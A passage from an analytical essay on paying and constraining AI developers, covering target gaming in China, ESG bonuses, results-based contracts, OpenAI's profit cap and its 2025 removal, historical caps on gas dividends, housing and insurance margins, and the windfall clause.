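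*China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century* (Luo and Qin, 2021) cites work suggesting that Li and Zhou's findings can reverse once errors in the data are corrected. Its own study of city leaders from 2000 to 2018, though, found that growth improved their chances of promotion, especially when neighbouring cities grew more slowly. *Growth at the Margin* (Chen, 2025) found that each extra point of city growth above target raised the probability of promotion by 9–10%. The evidence therefore looks firmer for cities than for provinces.

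The officials behaved as if targets mattered. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared reported growth with the targets local governments set for 2002 to 2015. Among prefectures, the level of government below provinces, 171 results just met or beat the target and only 36 just missed it. Genuine effort would have improved results across the whole range, without leaving a gap just below the target.

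Liaoning province later admitted inflating its GDP by about 20% between 2011 and 2014, and Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40% of its reported industrial output for 2016 did not exist, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese officials are suddenly coming clean over cooking the books*. National statisticians knew that local figures were overstated and adjusted them. But their corrections became too small after 2008, and official national growth was about 1.8 percentage points too high between 2010 and 2016, according to research summarised in NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate* (2019).

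However, Chen checked factories' reported output against their energy use and pollution, which are harder to fake, and concluded that over 80% of the jump in output at the target was real. Some of it piled up as unsold stock. Producing goods that nobody wants may be worse than inventing a number, since it uses up labour and fuel. *GDP growth and earnings management* found that companies in slow-growing provinces were more likely both to inflate their revenue and to overproduce.

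Local governments also borrowed to reach their targets, adding debt equal to 14% of China's GDP, according to *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI. Officials were rewarded for growth but not for keeping debt down, so this is roughly what Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict.

A target for safety led to similar behaviour. In 2004 China gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding them could block officials' promotions. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths bunched just below the ceilings, with a sharp drop in cases just above, which they took as a sign of manipulation. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that extended the incentive to city officials, but it also gave those officials a reason to hide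 deaths, so the fall probably overstates the improvement in safety. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such a scheme to imagine being the safety inspector and work out both how to make things safer and how to manipulate the figures.

An AI company could manipulate its figures more easily than a Chinese province could. The company often decides for itself whether an event counts as an incident, and outsiders may never learn that anything happened. Bonuses tied to accident figures therefore need an outside body that can define what counts as an incident and inspect the company's records.

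### Executives with social targets

Many large companies already tie part of their chief executive's pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) goals. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined 97 of the largest American companies and found that 52.6% used at least one such goal in 2020 (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2023).

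Bebchuk and Tallarita criticise these schemes on two grounds. First, the goals cover only narrow parts of what matters to workers, customers and others, which creates the multitask problem. Second, outsiders usually can't check how the company set the goals or scored the results, so a board that wants to pay its chief executive more can choose goals that are easy to meet.

Research on climate goals is more encouraging. A 2023 study by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein, described in the Stanford review *Feet to the Fire*, found that companies that linked pay to such goals later cut their emissions, with no detectable effect on operating performance or share price. But companies that already planned to cut emissions may be more likely to adopt these goals, so the bonuses may not have caused the whole reduction. Emissions can also be measured in tonnes, whereas there is no agreed unit for the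 safety of an AI system.

An article in ProMarket argues, in response to Bebchuk and Tallarita, that even an imprecise social goal may be useful if the company also weakens its managers' financial incentives, because they then have less reason to neglect everything else. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory and suggests that a safety bonus of a few million dollars will do little to influence an executive who keeps billions of dollars in shares.

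### Paying for results

Governments and donors have also written contracts that pay organisations for a specified public benefit. Two well-known ones avoided some of the problems above.

In 2010 investors put about £5 million into a social impact bond, a contract that repays investors only if a social programme works. The programme helped men leaving Peterborough prison in England after sentences of less than a year. Their reconvictions were compared with those of similar men released from other prisons. Investors would earn a return if reconvictions were at least 10% lower in any one group of about 1,000 men, or 7.5% lower across all the groups. Reconvictions were 8.4% lower in the first group, which was too little for an early payment. They were 9% lower across two groups combined, and investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year.

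The comparison with other prisons removed much of the noise from national crime trends. The contract counted every eligible man released, whether or not he accepted help, so the programme couldn't improve its score by choosing easy clients. It also counted each reconviction, so helping a man who had already reoffended could still improve the score. The government dropped a planned third group when it reorganised probation nationally.

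An AI developer could be paid in a similar way for a tutoring service, for example, if some schools received it a year before others. A product that reaches the whole country at once has no comparison group.

An advance market commitment is a promise, made before a product is available, to buy it if it meets a set standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers received the subsidy only for vaccines that met the standard and countries had asked for. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), report that manufacturers developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Two of the vaccines were already well advanced when the scheme began,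 so the money probably did more to expand supply than to speed up discovery.

This kind of contract works when the buyer can describe the benefit in advance and check that it was delivered. A government could promise to buy a cheap AI-designed antibiotic or a reliable test for deception in AI systems. It couldn't use the same contract to pay a developer for avoiding a disaster, because it couldn't tell whether the developer had been careful or lucky.

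### Paying leaders in the whole market

Companies could also avoid social measures by paying leaders in shares of a fund that owns the whole stock market instead of in company shares. The idea draws on "universal owner" theory, which James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). A large pension fund owns part of almost every listed company. If one company pollutes a river and another has to clean the water, the fund bears the cost through its stake in the second, so it has a reason to want less pollution.

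Suppose an executive holds $1 billion of shares in a developer worth $2 trillion. A risky launch would add $200 billion to the developer's value and take $300 billion from other listed companies, perhaps by making cyberattacks easier. Her shares would gain $100 million. If she instead held $1 billion in a fund covering a stock market worth $80 trillion, the market's net loss of $100 billion would cost her $1.25 million. She would then have a financial reason not to launch, though a fairly weak one.

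Whole-market pay could also slow a race. If the leaders of two rival developers owned equal stakes in both companies, each would gain as much from the other company's success as from their own company's, so enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model would fall to zero. A fund of listed shares wouldn't achieve this today, because OpenAI is private. Competition authorities might also object, because leaders who profit from a rival's success have less reason to undercut its prices.

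Roberto Tallarita's more basic objection in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) is that a market portfolio leaves out most people and most harms. It contains no stake in a worker's future wages or in the health of someone who owns no shares. The richest tenth of American households own about 90% of the stock that households hold, and an American index also doesn't reflect most of what happens to people abroad.

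For AI, this omission could reverse the incentive. If new software moved $200 billion a year from wages to profits, the public might be no better off, but the market fund would rise. An executive holding the fund would gain from replacing workers across the economy, not just at her own company. Whole-market pay is therefore better suited to dangers to business in general, such as cyberattacks or a pandemic, than to lost jobs or income.

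### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A narrower proposal, made in 2024, is to pay staff entirely in cash if they judge whether a new system is safe to build or release. AI companies pay them partly in shares, like other staff. An evaluator with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000 if her warning delayed a launch and the share price fell by 10%.

The strongest objection was that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses money by doing so. Colleagues may also be more willing to listen to an evaluator who is paid like everyone else and seems to be on their side. Defenders of the proposal answered that a company should act on the estimated risk, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money she has given up. They said that if a company would ignore a warning from someone on a salary, its procedure for handling risk is already broken. One person who raised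 the objection agreed in principle but doubted that real companies work so well, and still favoured cash on balance.

Others worried about the cost. One participant estimated that replacing the shares of a thousand engineers would cost about $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. Deciding who belongs in that group is harder. Executives usually make the final decision, so paying only the junior evaluators in cash would leave the executives' conflict of interest in place.

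Someone also suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then awarding them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone who needed a regular income, and evaluators who ran short of money while waiting could be easier to influence. Another idea, "windfall equity", would pay out only if AI safely brought large improvements to the world. That would be an outcome link, so it would face all the difficulties of measuring the outcome.

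Paying evaluators in cash needs no such measure, so it is one of the easier reforms to carry out. It removes a reason to stay silent without rewarding false alarms. A listed company could achieve nearly the same thing by requiring evaluators to sell their shares as soon as they receive them. Either way, the company would also have to protect evaluators from dismissal and deal with the shares they already own.

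### What AI developers do now

None of the publicly known pay terms at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX ties a leader's pay to AI safety or public welfare. Microsoft, which sells AI systems and has invested heavily in OpenAI, has come closer. After serious security breaches, it announced in 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. A board committee judges that work, so the scheme is open to Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection that outsiders can't check the score. But it shows that a large technology company can tie bonuses to preventing harm without a perfect measure.

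### Signs of failure

Bunching is the easiest sign of trouble to check. An auditor can count the results just above the target and those just below it. The counts should normally be similar, and a ratio of nearly five to one, as in Lyu and colleagues' data, calls for an investigation. One annual result from a single company is too little for this check, so the contract should require monthly figures or separate figures for each product.

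Changes to the measure also need watching. Chen notes that reported GDP in Tianjin's Binhai New Area fell from over 1 trillion yuan to 665.4 billion when the area revised its statistical methods and removed inflated data. An AI company could instead make its figures look better by relabelling "incidents" as "test anomalies". Some changes are justified, as Singapore's lower GDP target may be. The board should recalculate several past bonuses under the new terms, as Chan's staff did, and publish the difference before the change takes effect.

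A bonus that never falls suggests the target is too low or someone is managing the results. Comparing the measure with something the company doesn't control, such as insurance claims or customers' own incident reports, can help show which. This comparison is possible only if the company publishes what it pays. In February 2026 a member of Singapore's parliament asked for the range of National Bonuses from 2018 to 2024, and Chan's written reply gave the formula but not the payments.

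## Capping what investors can earn

A profit cap needs no measure of public welfare. Someone only has to record what each investor puts in and takes out, which accountants do anyway. Suppose an investor puts in *M*, the cap is *c* times that amount, and the stake would pay *R* if there were no cap. Then:

- the investor receives *R* or *cM*, whichever is smaller
- a named body receives *R* − *cM* if that is above zero, and otherwise nothing.

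OpenAI set *c* at 100 for its first investors. Someone who put in $10 million would keep the first $1 billion her stake earned, and OpenAI's nonprofit would get the rest. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

Adding up every investor's *cM* gives the ceiling for the whole company. Later rounds usually make up most of this total because they are much larger. A first round of $100 million capped at 100 times adds $10 billion to the ceiling, while a later investment of $13 billion capped at only 7 times adds $91 billion.

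The cap must also leave the investment worth making. If the company succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, the investor gets back an average of at most *pcM*, so she loses money on average unless *p* is at least 1/*c*. She needs at least a 1% chance of success if the cap is 100 times her investment, and more than 14% if it is 7 times. Early investors in a risky company therefore need a high cap, but in the launch-or-wait example only a low one made the developer wait.

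### Choosing the terms

A cap can limit the total return (as a multiple of the investment), the yearly return or the profit margin. The yearly return allowed by a cap on the multiple depends on how long the investment takes to pay out. A return of 100 times the investment is 58% a year over ten years and 26% a year over twenty. A yearly cap of 20%, compounded, allows 6.2 times the investment after ten years and 38 times after twenty.

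The choice between a fixed multiple and a compounding yearly cap affects how patient investors are. Under a fixed multiple, an investor who expects to reach the cap wants to reach it soon, since waiting brings her no more money. If the cap compounds at 20% a year, delaying a year for safety work raises it by 20%, so the delay may cost her nothing. But a compounding cap can grow faster than the company, and then the public never receives anything.

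A margin cap limits profit as a share of revenue. It is easy to check, but it doesn't limit total profit. A developer restricted to a 20% margin could earn $20 billion on costs of $80 billion, or $40 billion on costs of $160 billion if customers would pay the higher bill. The developer would therefore have a reason to buy more chips whether or not it needed them, an incentive that should especially concern anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing.

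The designer also has to decide whether all investors get the same cap. Later investors usually take less risk, so it makes sense to give them lower caps. But unequal caps leave the company with owners who want different things, because some reach their limit long before others.

Whoever receives the excess should be able to notice and object if the money goes elsewhere. A nonprofit that shares its directors with the company is badly placed to do this. The cap also gives the public little protection if the company and its investors can change it between themselves. A safer contract would let the cap change only with the consent of someone who represents the recipients and owns no shares.

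Finally, the contract should define "return" broadly. An investor may also be a supplier to the developer, as Microsoft, which sells computing power to OpenAI, is. If the cap covers only payments on the investment, the investor could collect more than the cap allows by overcharging for its services.

### OpenAI's cap from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) said it would negotiate a cap in advance with each investor and employee. It capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and expected lower multiples later. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and staff. OpenAI also said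 it might update the structure as the world changed.

The cap of 100 times was for first-round investors, though many people took it to apply to everyone. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects what outsiders later learned. In 2021 Sam Altman said the cap was down to "single digits", apparently for new investors. In 2023 the press reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI did not acknowledge the change.

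More details came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft reached trial. GeekWire reported on a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times. A footnote showed a 20% annual increase from 2025, enough to double the return in four years. This increase matches the press reports, so $92 billion was probably Microsoft's cap.

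Altman told Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped investors' and employees' profits. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI staff, lawyers and others, notes that he listed the caps among the safeguards that kept the company focused on its mission. But the parties to a contract can agree to change it. Microsoft could veto any change to its own profit rights, according to *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* by Holmes, Drew and Koehn. The public had no veto and depended on the nonprofit's board and on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities.

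In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total depended on whether OpenAI rewrote its "economic waterfall", the rules for who receives its profits and in what order. The first payment would be $10 billion. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) put the second at up to $30 billion if OpenAI rewrote the rules by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026, and at $10 billion if it did not.

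On 5 May OpenAI said it would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the restructuring closed on 28 October. According to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, Microsoft approved it in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors, employees and the nonprofit now hold ordinary shares with no ceiling on their value. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December, according to TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands*.

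### The case for lifting the cap

Ten days after the May announcement, OpenAI's lawyers set out its case in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They argued that OpenAI needed far more money than in 2019, while its competitors could offer ordinary shares. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year and Meta up to $65 billion. The lawyers said many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer investors or staff "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". They also argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control the technology.

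The letter was written to persuade an official who could have blocked the deal. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that it seems to conflict with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more than OpenAI wanted in its October 2024 round. They could both be true, though, if many of those offers depended on a new structure. SoftBank's published terms are stronger evidence, because they show how much of its investment depended on changing the old rules. They also show that SoftBank and its partners were willing to provide $20 billion even if the rules stayed.

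Altman gave a second reason in a letter to staff, published by OpenAI (2025). He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is only partly convincing. If competition keeps profits modest, investors will never reach their caps and should barely mind them. But they minded enough to withhold billions, so presumably they thought enormous profits were still possible. The argument is stronger if Altman means that investors now had other AI companies to invest in. An investor choosing between two similar companies will prefer the one without a cap, even if she thinks her returns will probably never reach it.

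In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, says that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Its old claim on profits above the cap would have paid out only after investors had received everything due to them, which might have taken decades or never happened.

### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up a claim worth hundreds of billions of dollars more than it received. He cites an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion when it restructured, and the nonprofit received 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

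How good the exchange was depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners and whether the caps would have kept rising. The table compares the nonprofit's share under three sets of terms. It excludes the nonprofit's right to extra shares and a smaller capped stake it held under the old structure. The middle column shows the share assuming every cap rises by 20% a year for ten years, bringing the total to about $1,684 billion.

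| Total paid to all owners ($bn) | Nonprofit, caps fixed at 272 | Nonprofit, caps risen to 1,684 | Nonprofit, 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 500 | 228 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 728 | 0 | 260 |
| 3,000 | 2,728 | 1,316 | 780 |

The nonprofit does better under the old terms once total payments pass about $368 billion if the caps are fixed, or nearly $2.3 trillion if they rise.

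Mowshowitz mainly argues that OpenAI is a bet on extreme success, so most of its expected profit lies above $1 trillion. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of paying out $300 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $3 trillion, the nonprofit could expect $298 billion under fixed caps but only $148 billion from its shares, so the switch to shares would halve its claim. If the caps had risen for ten years, the nonprofit could expect only $132 billion under them and would be slightly better off with the shares. The critics are right about the caps as OpenAI described them in 2019. But if the 20% increase applied to most investors, the nonprofit had already lost much of its claim before the restructuring. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI never published the individual caps.

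Mowshowitz also asks why OpenAI lifted the caps on returns from money it had already received. New investors might insist on uncapped shares, but earlier investors had already paid and accepted a limit. One answer is that Microsoft could block any new structure it disliked, which explains why Microsoft got a good deal but does not show that the public got one.

In a second letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) said that dropping both the caps and the nonprofit's claim to own any AGI would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" to investors. But it considered a legally enforceable duty to the mission more important and devoted most of the letter to it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems to have had similar priorities. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announces concessions on safety and on the use of charitable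 assets, but the caps did not return.

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, questioned whether the caps had ever meant much. When a lawyer asked whether a capped OpenAI would have kept its promise to remain a nonprofit, he said that depended on how high the cap was, and that with a "super high" cap it was "really a for-profit" (*Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, Fortune, 2026). The jury rejected his lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

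For most of its existence, OpenAI's cap on investor returns was too high to make investors cautious. It began to matter only when the company's value passed the total investors were allowed to earn, and by then they had hundreds of billions of dollars to gain by removing it.

### British gas dividends

Governments have capped investors' profits for much longer, often in exchange for a monopoly. In 1847 Parliament set a general limit of 10% a year on British gas companies' dividends. Once a company could comfortably pay 10%, its owners gained nothing from running it more cheaply.

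In the 1870s Parliament replaced the fixed limit with a sliding scale, starting in London. A typical scheme set a standard price of 3 shillings and 9 pence (45 pence) per thousand cubic feet of gas and a standard dividend of 10%. The maximum dividend rose by a quarter of a percentage point for every penny the company took off the price, and fell by the same amount for every penny it added. A company that cut its price to 39 pence could therefore pay up to 11.5%, and one that raised it to 49 pence could pay only 9%.

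This made the cap an outcome link, since owners could earn more only if customers paid less. It worked because almost everyone who bought gas cared about its price, and anyone could read the price on a bill. A company could still have cheated by selling gas that gave less light, so the law also set a minimum brightness, which official examiners tested. Parliament also began requiring companies to auction new shares. Otherwise directors could have sold them cheaply to existing owners, who would have collected more money under the same percentage limit.

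The scale's weakness was its fixed standard price. When coal became much more expensive during the First World War, companies had to raise prices, and their dividends fell through no fault of their own. Parliament granted temporary relief in 1918 and allowed standard prices to be revised from 1920. Versions of the scale survived for more than 70 years, until the government nationalised the industry in 1949.

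A developer could adopt a similar scale by allowing investors a higher return as the price of a given AI service falls. But AI prices have been falling quickly anyway, so the standard price would need frequent revision. Cheaper AI is also not necessarily safer, and there is no equivalent of the brightness test for most of the dangers.

### New York's Mitchell-Lama housing

New York State created the Mitchell-Lama programme in 1955 to produce homes for middle-income families. Developers received cheap mortgages and lower property taxes. In return, they accepted limits on rents and on their profit, typically 6% a year on the money they had invested. Any profit above that limit went to tenants as lower rents.

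The law let most owners leave after 20 years if they paid off the mortgage. Few had a reason to until property values rose. For example, if an owner who invested $5 million is allowed to earn $300,000 a year but could make a profit of $2 million at market rents, leaving is worth $1.7 million a year, and the gain grows as local rents rise. By the mid-2000s owners had withdrawn tens of thousands of apartments.

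Rental buildings left much more often than co-operatives, where the residents are the owners and at least two thirds of them had to agree to leave. A building's age also mattered, because if tenants had moved in before 1974, the apartments generally came under the city's other rent limits after the building left, so the owner gained less.

Mitchell-Lama provided cheap housing for at least as long as promised. The mistake was to set an exit date without considering how much an owner might gain by then. An AI developer's value can increase tenfold in a couple of years, so even a five-year lock on the cap may end just when the cap starts to matter.

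### Health insurers' margins

The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, capped insurers' margins by setting a minimum medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical claims. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80% for individuals and small groups and 85% for large groups. The rest of the premiums covers administration and profit. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers.

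*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) explains why requiring insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on claims weakens their incentive to keep claims low. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims must refund $1, so it keeps $20. If it lets claims rise to $80, it owes no refund and still keeps $20. The insurer therefore bears the whole cost of bargaining with hospitals or checking bills to keep claims below $80, and gets none of the savings.

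Cicala and colleagues tested whether insurers responded to the rule, using accounts from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers that had usually been below the new minimum with those that already met it, before and after the rule took effect. Claims at the insurers that had been below the minimum rose by 7% in the individual market and by about 2% in the group market, though the group-market estimate is imprecise. The increase was almost exactly enough to reach the minimum, and premiums did not fall.

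Relabelling office costs as medical claims can't explain this, because administrative spending fell by much less than claims rose. But customers may have benefited, because insurers had probably covered some costs that patients used to pay themselves, as Marone told the American Economic Association. Cicala and colleagues therefore don't say whether the rule did more harm than good, only that it failed to lower premiums as intended.

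Margins kept shrinking. Zhao notes that the average ratio in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016. That is far above the minimum, so other changes, such as the 2014 ban on charging most sick people higher premiums, probably explain much of the rise.

Refunds totaled nearly $2.8 billion by the end of 2015, and the regulator has cited them, along with rising ratios, as evidence of success. An AI regulator with a margin cap could make the same mistake if it counted the money a developer returned but overlooked the developer's increased spending on everything else.

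### Why some caps lasted

| Cap | Who could end it | Did competitors face it too? | How owners could still earn more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sliding scale | Parliament | Local monopolies, so few competitors | Lower prices | Lasted until nationalisation |
| Medical loss ratio | Congress | Yes, apart from nonprofits and some employers' schemes | More revenue, including from higher costs | In force since 2011 |
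| Mitchell-Lama | Each owner, after 20 years | No | Leaving | Lost many apartments |
| OpenAI | The company and its investors, with regulators' acceptance | No | Renegotiating | Ended after six years |

Only a legislature could remove the two caps that lasted. With the other two, the people who would profit from removal could start the process themselves, and in both cases they did so once the gain was large. Four cases can't prove that this difference determined which caps lasted, but the pattern is unsurprising.

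The surviving caps also left owners a way to earn more within the rule, which probably reduced the pressure to change it. The insurers' case shows, however, that the permitted way must be one the public wants. For the same reason, a steep sliding scale, under which investors keep perhaps 10% of everything above a certain level, might last longer than a hard limit.

Competition for capital supports OpenAI's account. A gas company could raise money under a cap because it had a captive market and paid 10% when British government bonds paid about 3%. OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars while its competitors offered uncapped returns. A cap on every developer would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country. Investors could still move their money abroad or into other industries, so even a common cap would have to be generous.

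A single company can keep a cap more easily if it no longer needs outside money, but leading AI developers are far from that point. A developer that wanted to preserve its existing caps could offer uncapped shares to new investors only, as Mowshowitz suggested. This would save part of the public's claim, though each new funding round would reduce it.

### Signs of failure

The simplest check on a cap is to add up the investors' ceilings each year and compare the total with the company's value. If the ceilings grow faster, the public's claim is shrinking, even if nobody has formally changed the cap. Had OpenAI published the figures, this comparison would have shown its reported 20% increase before it took effect. The calculation should also include exemptions for particular investors, staff or subsidiaries, because a cap with many small exceptions may cover very little of the profit.

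Selling uncapped stakes to new investors can reduce what the nonprofit receives. Suppose OpenAI had kept its old caps, totaling $272 billion, and sold an uncapped fifth of its future profits to a new investor. If it then paid out $1 trillion, the new investor would get $200 billion and the nonprofit would get $528 billion instead of $728 billion. The old investors would still get their full $272 billion, so they would have little reason to object.

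Under a margin cap, an auditor should watch for spending that rises faster than the amount of service the developer provides, and for a margin that lands just under the limit year after year. Cicala and colleagues found similar clustering near a limit among insurers, many of whose ratios were close to 80% by 2013. The auditor should also compare what the company pays its own investors for chips, computing power and loans with what other customers pay.

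A funding offer that depends on changing the cap may be the earliest warning that the cap could be removed. SoftBank published such a condition almost seven months before OpenAI's cap ended. Whoever is due to receive the returns above the cap should commission an independent valuation of its claim when such an offer appears, while it can still refuse to sell.

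## Promising away a share of extreme profits

OpenAI's investors pushed to remove its profit cap once profits above the cap began to look likely. The people who designed the windfall clause hoped to avoid this kind of fight by getting developers to commit years in advance. A developer would promise to give away part of its profits, but only from profits so large that nobody yet counts on them.

### The brackets

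O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a contract between a developer and a "distributor", a body that would spend the money. The developer's annual payment depends on its worldwide profit before tax, measured as a share of world output (the value of everything the world produces in a year). The rates rise in brackets, as they do for income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, which gives these thresholds:

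| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A developer with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the last $800 billion ($160 billion). The total is $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of its profit.

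The company would owe far less if AI made the whole world richer. If world output were $200 trillion, a profit of $2 trillion would be 1% of it, and the payment would fall to $18 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues intended this, because a profit that looks extraordinary today may look modest in a much larger economy, but displaced workers would still need the money.

The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. It costs a developer about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and it lets the distributor learn its job while the sums are small. A developer that has paid for years will also find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

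Most of today's leading developers would owe nothing. OpenAI is losing money. Anthropic's cash flow is far below the $120 billion threshold, and its accounts show a loss. Mowshowitz explains that the company's rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued, producing a paper loss of $80 billion. A contract based on reported profit would have counted the company's rise in value as a loss. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned roughly $159 billion before tax in 2025, much of it from advertising, so it would owe 1% of the $39 billion above the threshold, or about $390 million.

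Even a very successful developer might never reach the 20% bracket. A developer that earned $500 billion a year could be worth $10 trillion, at 20 times its profit, and would owe only $3.8 billion. These rates also would not have changed the decision in the launch-or-wait example, where waiting became more profitable only if the developer promised away more than 79% of its profit above the threshold.

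### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several bodies that could distribute the money. Experts in fields such as public health and economics could run a fund that made grants wherever they would do the most good. No manager could approve a grant that mainly helped her own country, and a contract would let an outside party sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose. Alternatively, a board could oversee teams that used AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

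The simplest version is a trust that benefits all living people equally. Split this way, $170.8 billion a year comes to about $20 a person. That is ten days' income for someone living on $2 a day, but barely noticeable to most Americans, including those who have lost their jobs to AI. Compensating displaced workers would require fewer recipients or much higher rates.

### Why sign early

Promising a share of windfall profits costs a developer little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a developer in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and would then owe about $488 billion a year under the promise. After discounting those payments by 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance, they put the cost of the promise at about $650 million, which was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

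In return, they argue, the developer would win customers' goodwill, recruit idealistic staff more easily and run less risk of punitive taxes or nationalisation. Companies have felt pressure from this last risk before. Union Minière, which mined the Belgian Congo's uranium, made so much money from the atomic bomb programme that in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

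The promise is no longer so cheap. Suppose a developer now has a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion a year, starting in ten years, and world output stays at $120 trillion. By the same method, signing would cost it about $60 billion, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that the cost would rise as windfall profits became more likely, and they called the project time-sensitive.

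### The legal case

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors may give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable. Judges usually defer to the directors' judgment. Delaware courts have used the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. Payments under the clause would exceed 10% of profit only when a developer earned about $2.3 trillion.

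For larger payments, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the board made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them. Paying him that much outright in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options gave him only a remote chance of making it. The comparison helps a board that makes the promise while a windfall is unlikely, and helps much less if the board already expects the money. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic should find the promise easier to justify, because they are already required to weigh the public benefit.

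The signed promise would bind the developer like any other contract if the distributor gave something in return, such as setting up programmes. American courts also often enforce promises to charities that gave nothing in return, though California and New York require evidence that someone acted in reliance on the promise. A shareholder who objected would probably have to sue within three years of the signing, because Delaware courts don't treat each later payment as a new wrong. No court has ruled on a windfall clause, so these are lawyers' predictions.

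### Ways round the clause

A developer could move its profits to a company that hasn't signed the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues would stop it from using a subsidiary for this by binding the parent company and adding up the profits of all its subsidiaries. A break-up is harder to deal with. If a developer earning $2 trillion split into two independent companies earning $1 trillion each, both would stay in the 1% bracket, and together they would owe $17.6 billion instead of $170.8 billion. The contract should therefore keep adding their profits together for some years after a split.

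Spending is an easier way to reduce profit. In the 20% bracket, a developer that spent another $100 billion renting chips would cut its payment by $20 billion, so its owners would bear only $80 billion of the cost. The clause would in effect subsidise the race for computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic already has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. O'Keefe and colleagues want accounting rules that let a company "prudently reinvest" its profits without penalty, but that would widen the loophole unless someone outside the company decides what is prudent.

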